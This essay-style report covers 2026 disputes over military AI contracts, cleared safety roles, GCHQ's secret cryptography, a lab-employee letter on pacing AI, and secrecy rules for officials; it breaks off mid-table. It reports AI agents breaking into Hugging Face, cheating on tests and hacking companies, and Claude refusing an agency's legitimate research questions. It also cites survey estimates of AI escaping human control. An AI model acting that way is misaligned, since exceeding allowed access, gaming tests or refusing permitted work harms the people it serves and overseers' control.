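Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions within three weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that it covers covert acts, not a supplier's open arguments about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First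 Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from all dealings with the company. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, interpreted a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would break its terms. The majority thought it was reasonable to fear that a model might refuse during combat,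 whatever the developer's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

The two courts read similar facts very differently. Lin had also considered refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but gave them little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked quickly to solve the problem. The appeals judges also decided that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

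Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority in the Washington ruling concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot touch a model after delivery. Training a model to refuse some requests is a standard safety method, so the ruling lets the department treat ordinary safety work as a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

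Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. Military contractors have to remove Claude when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks it will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

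Michael was still complaining about Anthropic's restrictions in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), saying that the company forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. His list is broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the undisputed facts. He gave the interview the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. They closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, then fell back towards it the next morning.

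The Pentagon's purchasing power had mixed results. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in ordinary bargaining. It kept the last two despite a deadline, a presidential order and a designation that it estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if fully enforced. The penalties did more damage through third parties. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Other developers now know they could face similar losses if they refuse the Pentagon's terms.

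The government also still wanted Anthropic's models. News reports in April said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Claude Mythos Preview. Because the government needs these models, it has less power over Anthropic than its budget suggests.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on AI in classified settings on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI names three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also argues that the agreement's safeguards are stronger than those in any earlier classified contract, including Anthropic's.

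The contract nevertheless allows the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It bars the system from independently directing weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the protection is only as strong as those rules. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that leaves commanders some room. OpenAI says the contract fixes these laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this claim best for testing, where it cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but the sentence on human control gives no date.

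OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models. They run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field such as a drone's own computer, and OpenAI controls their filters and can update them. It can therefore check whether the department respects the limits, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI also has more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had, yet the Pentagon accepted this in the same week that it called Anthropic a threat to its operations. That makes it harder to believe that technical control was the department's main worry.

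On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added a surveillance clause to their agreement. It says the department will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The clause improves on the first version, which ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out the case Anthropic had described, in which the AI collects more than its user meant to.

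OpenAI did not say in its statement whether the agreement would oblige it to hand over AGI. The clauses it published give the department a right to use a system that OpenAI runs, but none requires the company to transfer a model. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. If OpenAI offered a far more capable model under the same contract, the department could presumably use it for any lawful purpose while OpenAI kept the model. The unpublished clauses might cover a transfer. The government also has powers outside the contract, such as the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use.

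### Cleared staff on a company's payroll

OpenAI also promises that cleared engineers will work alongside the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", but none of the contract language it published mentions staff. OpenAI says the researchers will help improve the systems over time. It does not say how many there will be, what they will see, or whether they can stop a use they think breaks the rules. There seems to be no public account of what they have done since.

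Such a post could still be useful. A company researcher knows how the model was trained and can help change its filters, which a Pentagon official cannot do. The researcher also works for an employer that can withdraw from the contract. If more developers adopt this arrangement, people who want to influence military AI will have less reason to enter government early to get a clearance.

Government officials decide what to buy, write the requirements, compare suppliers and approve particular uses, while a researcher at an AI company sees only that company's product and has no vote on policy. The company job also depends on the contract, and Anthropic's experience shows how quickly a contract can end. The government grants the researcher's security clearance and can revoke it, which gives it some control over who monitors its use of AI. The company also earns money from the uses the researcher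 is supposed to question.

### What officials could do

The dispute includes several documented cases of officials changing, or trying to change, a safeguard. Hegseth's January memorandum removed limits from every future AI contract, and Michael spent three months trying to remove the last two from Anthropic's. In the other direction, the department agreed to the surveillance clause of 2 March, although OpenAI does not say which side proposed it. These decisions involved political appointees or senior negotiators, and the public record does not show that a safety-minded official lower down changed any of the outcomes.

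Career staff at the Pentagon had done relevant work, but their superiors ignored it. The department's security agency had cleared Anthropic, and the department and its cloud suppliers tested each new Claude model before it went into use. Nobody at the department had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March.

The department's own regulations also require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence before it designates a supplier. A well-placed intelligence official might hope to influence this kind of decision, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the assessment himself. He said his office had taken over the task for AI after a reorganisation, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nobody had changed the regulation.

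These shortcuts were among Lin's reasons for striking down one designation, but the appeals court treated the department's failure to follow the other law's procedures as harmless. An official who had insisted on the proper steps might therefore have delayed the designation or exposed its weaknesses, but might also have produced a better record for it and made it harder to overturn.

Directive 3000.09 is the best example of officials' work that has lasted. The department issued the current version three years before the dispute, and OpenAI's contract adopted its requirement for rigorous testing. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, argues that the directive already sets the standard the Pentagon needs. He wants testers to measure a model's accuracy at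 a specific task and approve it only for that task, instead of declaring it safe for government use in general. He also doubts that a general model would be fit for autonomous targeting unless it was trained for it.

That is close to Amodei's argument about weapons, but it puts the decision with government testers instead of a supplier. Suppose a tester found that a model misidentified one vehicle in 20 in dusty conditions. The tester could refuse to approve it for choosing targets and still approve it for sorting maintenance reports. Hegseth could hardly call that refusal a company's veto. He could overrule the tester, but he would be doing so despite a written test result.

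80,000 Hours is therefore right that insiders can affect safety through procurement, but its review barely discusses how much their influence depends on their superiors. In 2026 those superiors wanted fewer restrictions. An official in a testing or policy office could still influence which uses the department approved, but a junior contracting officer who wanted stricter terms would have been working against a written order from the secretary.

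### What security professionals think

Someone pushing for change from inside needs colleagues who take the risks seriously, and there seem to be some. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people that the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Respondents included civilian officials, military officers and technical experts. 87% were current or former US government employees, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

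The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Only one in four put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Most respondents seem to think that AI could escape human control without causing such a catastrophe, unless they understood the two questions differently. Even so, 61% of those who answered both relevant questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable.

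Respondents also doubted their institutions and saw no mechanism for acting on a warning that humans were losing control. Asked whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 26% said it would be difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up. Respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries as the top threat to national security, ahead of loss of control.

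The survey does not show what the agencies as a whole believe. The institute sought out experts, and more than 93% of respondents had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, supported the project. The foreword says the sample size was meant to guard against bias, but a larger sample cannot correct for bias in who agrees to answer 70 questions. The survey also closed before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so concern may have grown since.

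A recruit who talked to colleagues about loss of control would probably not seem eccentric, at least to those who work on AI. But if many of them are already worried, one more worried person adds little. The respondents' answers suggest that agencies lack people who can build tests and emergency procedures more than they lack people who see the need for them.

### Whether safety staff make harmful uses respectable

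Critics can argue that safety researchers who join military projects do harm by making those projects look responsible. OpenAI's statement shows how this could happen. It offers the presence of company personnel "in the loop" as additional assurance on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Readers who trust safety researchers may feel reassured without knowing whether any of them can stop anything. If one of them saw a breach, secrecy rules could keep them from telling the public, who would stay reassured.

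Amodei made a version of this charge in an internal memo quoted in Lin's order, calling the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the department's business, so his word isn't enough to settle it. But OpenAI has published little that would let an outsider prove him wrong.

The strongest reply is that the military will use AI whether or not safety researchers take part. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon, which used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. If a system is going into use anyway, it is better to have someone present who knows how it fails. A researcher who discovers that a model invents details in intelligence summaries could prevent a strike on the wrong building, which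 would easily outweigh a small gain in respectability for the project.

This reply is convincing when the danger is that the system will fail. It is much weaker when the system does what its owners want but its purpose is harmful. A surveillance tool that makes fewer mistakes is better at tracking people, so a safety researcher who improves it may make matters worse. Someone considering one of these jobs should ask which uses the work will support, as well as how careful the employer is.

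The downside also depends on how well known the person is. An army civilian who tests software at Fort Belvoir lends a project very little credibility, because no press release mentions them. A well-known alignment researcher at a company lends a good deal, and should want something in return, such as written authority to halt a particular use and a cleared official outside the project to report to. A researcher who gets neither can still resign, and their departure will be visible even if secrecy rules prevent them from explaining it.

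## How Britain kept public-key cryptography secret

Secrecy rules can keep a researcher's results from the public as well as their reasons for resigning. Nobody outside government can yet measure how much this harms AI safety, because the classified work is too recent, but an older case is now public. Between about 1970 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which most internet security now relies on. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. American academics found the same ideas independently and published them from 1976, so we can compare what the ideas led to in secret and in the open.

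### Sending a secret to a stranger

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, the recipe for scrambling and unscrambling them. The key had to travel by some safe route. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes bank couriers racing across the country with padlocked briefcases, and an American government service that moved tons of keys around the world. Large networks made the problem worse. If every pair among 1,000 users needs its own key, someone has to make and deliver 499,500 keys.

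Public-key cryptography removes the need for couriers. The recipient makes something like an open padlock, gives copies to anyone who asks, and keeps the only key. A sender who has never met her can use a copy to lock a message in a box that only she can open.

The RSA method, which takes its name from Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, makes such a padlock out of whole numbers. Here it is with numbers small enough to check on a calculator:

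1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and keeps them secret. She publishes their product, 55, and an exponent, 3.
2. She works out a private exponent, 7. It works because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than 20, and 20 is a multiple of both 5 − 1 and 11 − 1.
3. The sender wants to send the number 4. He calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 9.
4. The recipient calculates 9⁷ = 4,782,969, divides by 55 and gets the remainder, 4.

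An eavesdropper who sees 55, 3 and 9 has to split 55 into its two primes to find the private exponent. That is easy for 55, but nobody has published a way to do it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, estimated that the legitimate users' work grows with roughly the square or cube of the number of digits, while the eavesdropper's grows with the fourth root of the number itself. For a 100-digit number, that is about ten million steps for the users and about 10²⁵ for the eavesdropper.

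### The same ideas twice

James Ellis, who worked in GCHQ's communications security group, assumed like everyone else that secret messages required a shared secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that a wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The receiver needed no secret in advance because he took part in the scrambling. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and in January 1970 he proved that it could in principle, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build.

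Mathematicians and engineers at GCHQ studied the idea for three years and found no practical version. In late 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had given up a doctorate in number theory and joined GCHQ about six weeks earlier, heard about the problem from his mentor and solved it at home that evening. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried. His method is a special case of RSA in which the published product also serves as the exponent. His colleague and childhood friend Malcolm Williamson soon found other methods. In the simplest, two people each combine their own secret number with publicly known numbers, exchange the results, and arrive at the same key.

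The first date in the table is that of Ellis's internal report, and the others come from Cocks's talk *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008):

| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, January 1976 | Six years |
| Method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Three years and five months |
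| Agreeing a key in public | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About two years |

The Americans didn't know about the British work. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie later accepted that the two sides had invented the idea in parallel. By the last of the three ideas, GCHQ's lead had shrunk to about two years. Williamson didn't write up his simplest method until August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published it.

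### What GCHQ did with its lead

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied intelligence services and seriously considered using it. Its engineers preferred Williamson's approach. They worried about authentication, because a sender could not be sure that a public key came from the intended recipient rather than an enemy. They also needed special hardware, which would still have been very slow. Since the aim was to save money on delivering keys, GCHQ decided against it, and Chalkdust quotes Cocks as thinking this was correct at the time. Cocks learned of the American version of his method from *Scientific American*.

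Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance. Soldiers get their keys through a chain of command and rarely need to write securely to strangers, whereas businesses do so constantly. He goes too far in writing that the British did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, since both Ellis and Cocks say they started from that problem. His point about digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, is stronger. The British hadn't thought of signatures, and Ellis was still worrying about impostors when he learned from Diffie and Hellman's first paper how to deal with them.

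GCHQ planned to reveal the work in 1987, but a retired intelligence officer's memoir, *Spycatcher*, embarrassed the government that year and made officials cautious. They released Ellis's account in December 1997, about a month after his death, as Cocks was about to give a public talk on related work and expected awkward questions.

Discovering public-key cryptography twice probably did little harm. If GCHQ had published in 1974, open research might have begun two or three years sooner. But the first commercial products did not appear until around 1985, mostly because they needed better technology. Secrecy did more harm through what GCHQ's own version missed.

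### What outsiders added

Ellis defended the secrecy in his 1987 account. Most scientists want to publish first, he wrote, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. That is a good reason to hide a cipher's weaknesses but a weaker one to hide public-key cryptography, which is secure even when an enemy knows the method and is most useful to people who have never met.

The American papers attracted far more people than GCHQ could have hired. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed using elliptic curves for public-key cryptography, which gives the same security with much shorter keys and so lowers the expense that had put GCHQ off. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and Netscape followed in 1994 with SSL, which secured connections to websites. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic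 Iconoclast* calls public-key cryptography and digital signatures the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet.

Outsiders also found faults. If the eavesdropper in the example above suspects that the message is 4, she can encrypt 4 herself with the published numbers, get 9, and know that she guessed right. Cocks's two-page note didn't cover this attack. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a method that mixes a new random number into every encryption, so the same message looks different each time, and they proved that breaking it is as hard as a known mathematical problem. Other researchers broke versions of RSA that used small exponents, and in 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a private key by timing the calculations.

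Public researchers also attacked each other's inventions. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a rival to RSA based on finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis admitted that nobody in his closed community had anticipated it. Shamir broke it four years later. If an agency had adopted such a scheme in secret, only its own staff could have caught the flaw.

Publication also let the Americans speak publicly about their work. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineers' institute that published Hellman's papers and suggested that the institute might be breaking arms-export law. Meyer acted on his own initiative, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), but the threat alarmed academics. Hellman presented two students' papers for them at a conference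 that October, because Stanford's lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. Nobody prosecuted him. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who tells the story in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried and failed to get a law restricting such research. Inman settled for a voluntary system in which cryptographers submitted their papers for review before publication, and it collapsed after about a decade.

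The press supported Hellman, and anyone could read the work he was defending. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson had known the technique for years, but they couldn't testify about it or write to a newspaper. Cocks could not answer academics who asked him about the rumours. American officials who move into public debate today have more freedom, though they must still submit some of their writing for prepublication review.

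A public reputation doesn't guarantee success or good judgement. Hellman and Diffie lost their campaign for a longer key in the government's standard cipher, and Hellman later regretted listening to his ego instead of trying to understand both sides. But Inman came to agree with much of their view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's.

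### What insiders knew about the DES cipher

That standard cipher is the best evidence that classified staff sometimes know more than the open field and use that knowledge to protect the public. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It consulted the NSA and chose a design from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES works the old way, with one shared key. The government published the whole method but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in it.

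Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA), published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines the key with each message so that the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two, much as adding the same unknown number to 10 and 13 leaves them 3 apart. The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key.

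In each of its 16 rounds, DES uses eight small look-up tables called S-boxes to scramble the difference between two messages. If one input difference nearly always produced the same output difference, an attacker could predict the pattern through every round and work back to the key. The designers chose tables in which no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference produce the same output difference. The attack therefore needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which makes it impractical.

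Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed shortly before their book went to press that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explains that IBM deliberately stayed silent after discussions with the NSA, because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries.

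Public evidence only partly supports the common claim that the NSA strengthened the S-boxes. Coppersmith credits the IBM team and mentions only "technical advice" from the NSA, though he was defending his own work. The Senate committee's staff concluded in 1978 that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design.

The NSA's other contribution weakened DES. It wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits (ones and zeros) to 48, and they compromised on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made trying every key 256 times easier. The Senate staff reported that most scientists they consulted thought 56 bits would be enough for at least five to ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect people and companies against everyone except a country determined to break the codes.

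Insiders therefore improved a public system and weakened it at the same time, and someone who joined the NSA to protect the public would have worked for an agency that wanted both. The improvement reached the public because a company built the cipher and the government published it. Similarly, nuclear officials wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's uncleared engineers could use. The Japanese company NTT designed its cipher FEAL without the warning IBM had received, and from 1988 outsiders used early forms of the differential attack on it. The outside world took some 14 years to catch up on this attack, far longer than it took with public-key cryptography.

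### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued against secrecy in an April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that, by default, the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Outside specialists who might have spotted a mistake would not know there was anything to check.

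This could happen without a government AGI project, since companies can keep secrets too. A state project would probably shrink the group further, because clearances would exclude most foreign citizens and anyone who failed the vetting, and the field already has few specialists.

GCHQ's experience supports Kokotajlo on the value of extra people. Its staff were stuck for three years until a newcomer looked at the problem, and they got digital signatures, which they badly needed, from outside. But the small closed group invented public-key cryptography first, and Cocks thinks people at GCHQ share half-formed ideas more readily than academics do. A secret AGI team might be as inventive as an open one. To control a dangerous system, though, it would also need to find the flaws in its own methods, and the larger open community did best at finding flaws in public-key cryptography.

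An important difference between cryptography and AI is access. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than paper and their own ideas to rediscover what GCHQ knew. Someone studying whether a frontier model deceives its users needs the model, often including its parameters, and a lot of computing power. If a company or agency restricts access to the model, outsiders can't repeat the work. They can study open models, but these lag behind the frontier, and the most worrying behaviour may appear first in the restricted ones. The loss from secrecy could therefore be much greater in AI than it was in cryptography.

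A delay of two to six years did little harm in the 1970s, when computers were too slow to use public-key cryptography. But if companies automate AI research as soon as many of their technical staff expect, a safety method kept secret for three years may come out after the decisions it was meant to inform.

The same dependence on access weakens the case for staying outside. An academic without a frontier model may have less to publish than Hellman did, and a company can give outsiders access, as Anthropic did with METR. How much a researcher gives up by taking a cleared role depends on the job they leave. Someone who studies open models and publishes the results gives up outside criticism and public recognition, as Cocks did. A company researcher whose employer already restricts publication gives up less. A nuclear weapons specialist gives up almost nothing, because the law would have kept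 most of that work secret.

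## The 2026 campaign to slow AI and what officials may say

A recruit to a cleared role also gives up some freedom to argue in public. This matters more when public argument is achieving something. In 2026, staff at AI companies asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown, several researchers resigned in protest, and members of Congress took up their warnings.

### The letter of 28 July

Employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".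 They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement does not describe the tools. In a piece that the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, guessed that the signers wanted work on treaty design, serious talks with China, and technology to check compliance. If the two countries agreed to train nothing above a certain size until safety tests reached a set standard, each would need a way to detect a larger training run in the other's data centres.

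akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day and counted 1,134 people, of whom 267 withheld their names. By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were missing when Alexander wrote, though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

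The signers were a small minority of the workforce. Andrew Trask compared the names with LinkedIn's staff numbers and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. LinkedIn's numbers include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among senior researchers was probably much higher.

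Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the signers had played down the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from hacking to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought that was right, because it let people with very different fears sign.

The organisers collected names only from people at AI companies, so serving officials could not sign the letter, but former officials who had moved to a company could. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, signed as a consultant to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, signed as an OpenAI executive. There seems to be no comparable letter from American government staff.

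### The letter and the break-in

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused what happened next. Some efforts to slow AI had begun before either event. Anthropic had called in June for a verifiable way to pause, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. On 11 July, protesters walked from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's, as Sloan (2026) describes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. They demanded that the head of every major lab commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. The United States and China were also already expected to begin talks on AI in September, so those talks can't be credited to the letter.

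Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to stop training. He also said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. Alexander noticed how close this was to the letter's wording and wondered if it was a covert nod, but Altman attributed the pause to the break-in.

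The letter's clearest effect was OpenAI's endorsement. The company said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic's endorsement added less, since it had asked for much the same in June. Neither company promised to slow down. Alexander argues that the letter still mattered inside the companies, because everyone there now knew that their bosses found it acceptable to favour a slowdown. Meta is a partial exception, because its chief scientist signed on the same day that Zuckerberg complained about his rivals' talk of doom.

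Both events influenced politics that autumn. On 3 September, state lawmakers published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), in which they called reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies a warning shot. They also asked AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing, as the letter had proposed. METR had published its 91-page report on the break-in a week earlier, and Platformer describes a debate over whether the findings should push lawmakers to speed up work on the means to pace AI.

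Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. The bill went far beyond what the signers had asked for. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted. Her use of the insiders' warnings as evidence is the best sign that those warnings had some political value.

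The White House accord that companies signed in September covered internal controls and auditors, and there seems to be no public American programme to build the tools the letter's signers wanted. On this record, the break-in changed companies' behaviour more than the letter did, though the letter had more influence on what people asked for. An earlier case supports that reading. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no AI system had broken into another company that spring, and no major company paused.

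### What an official may say

Everyone who gets an American security clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. They promise for life not to reveal classified information without permission, and to check first if they are unsure whether something is classified. People who get access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), the category that protects intelligence sources and methods, sign a second agreement. It requires them to submit to the agency any writing, including novels, that contains SCI or describes activities related to it before they show it to anyone without the right clearance, including editors and uncleared co-authors. The agency promises to reply within 30 working days.

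This second agreement is the main source of prepublication review, so someone who has only held a Secret clearance has a lighter review duty than a former NSA analyst. Some agencies add wider rules. The CIA, for example, wants to see almost anything its former staff write about intelligence.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that such agreements are binding. Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst in Saigon, had published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of the city, without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. In *Snepp v. United States*, the court still ruled against him, six to three and without hearing oral argument, and he had to hand over everything he earned from the book. He lost because he skipped the review, so even a former official who is certain that a text is harmless can't safely publish without it.

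Five former intelligence and military employees challenged the prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules were too vague for authors to know what to submit, that reviewers had too much discretion, and that reviews could take months. One of them, the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman, waited about eleven months for the agency to clear a book. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that they had standing to sue but found the rules reasonable, relying heavily on *Snepp*. The Supreme Court declined to take the case the next year. An author can still sue over a particular deletion, but that is slow and expensive.

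Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave opinions alone, at least when the author has left government. Serving employees have less freedom to speak, because their agency can object that an article would interfere with their work, and the First Amendment does not protect what they say as part of their official duties.

The Hatch Act limits party politics too. No federal employee may campaign at work, and staff at the NSA, the CIA and most other intelligence agencies may not actively campaign for a party or candidate even in their free time. They can still vote, donate, give their opinions and sign a petition about AI, since slowing down AI is not a party platform. Before the November elections, they could not have knocked on doors for a candidate who supported the Sanders bill, but testers at CAISI could have done so after work because they belong to the Commerce Department. These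 limits end when a person leaves federal employment.

Officials who find something wrong can also use protected channels. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The law covers serious abuses, legal violations and false statements to Congress, but explicitly excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An NSA evaluator could therefore use it to report that a superior had hidden a test result from Congress, but not to object that companies were building AI too fast.

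The process also depends on the officials in charge. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence kept a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine from Congress for weeks, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Other laws forbid agencies from revoking whistleblowers' clearances as punishment, but courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions.

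Civil servants outside intelligence have a broader right to speak, and may give the press unclassified evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public safety unless a statute forbids its release. That exception matters at CAISI because federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets. A tester who found a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model could report it to an inspector general or Congress, but might break the law by describing it to a newspaper.

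### One article under the rules

Suppose a woman who tested AI models for the NSA, with access to SCI, left the agency in the spring of 2026. On 26 August she reads METR's report and drafts an article supporting the July letter. The article is invented, but the rules above would apply to it. Four of its sentences show what reviewers would probably do:

| Sentence in her draft | Likely result |
|---|---|
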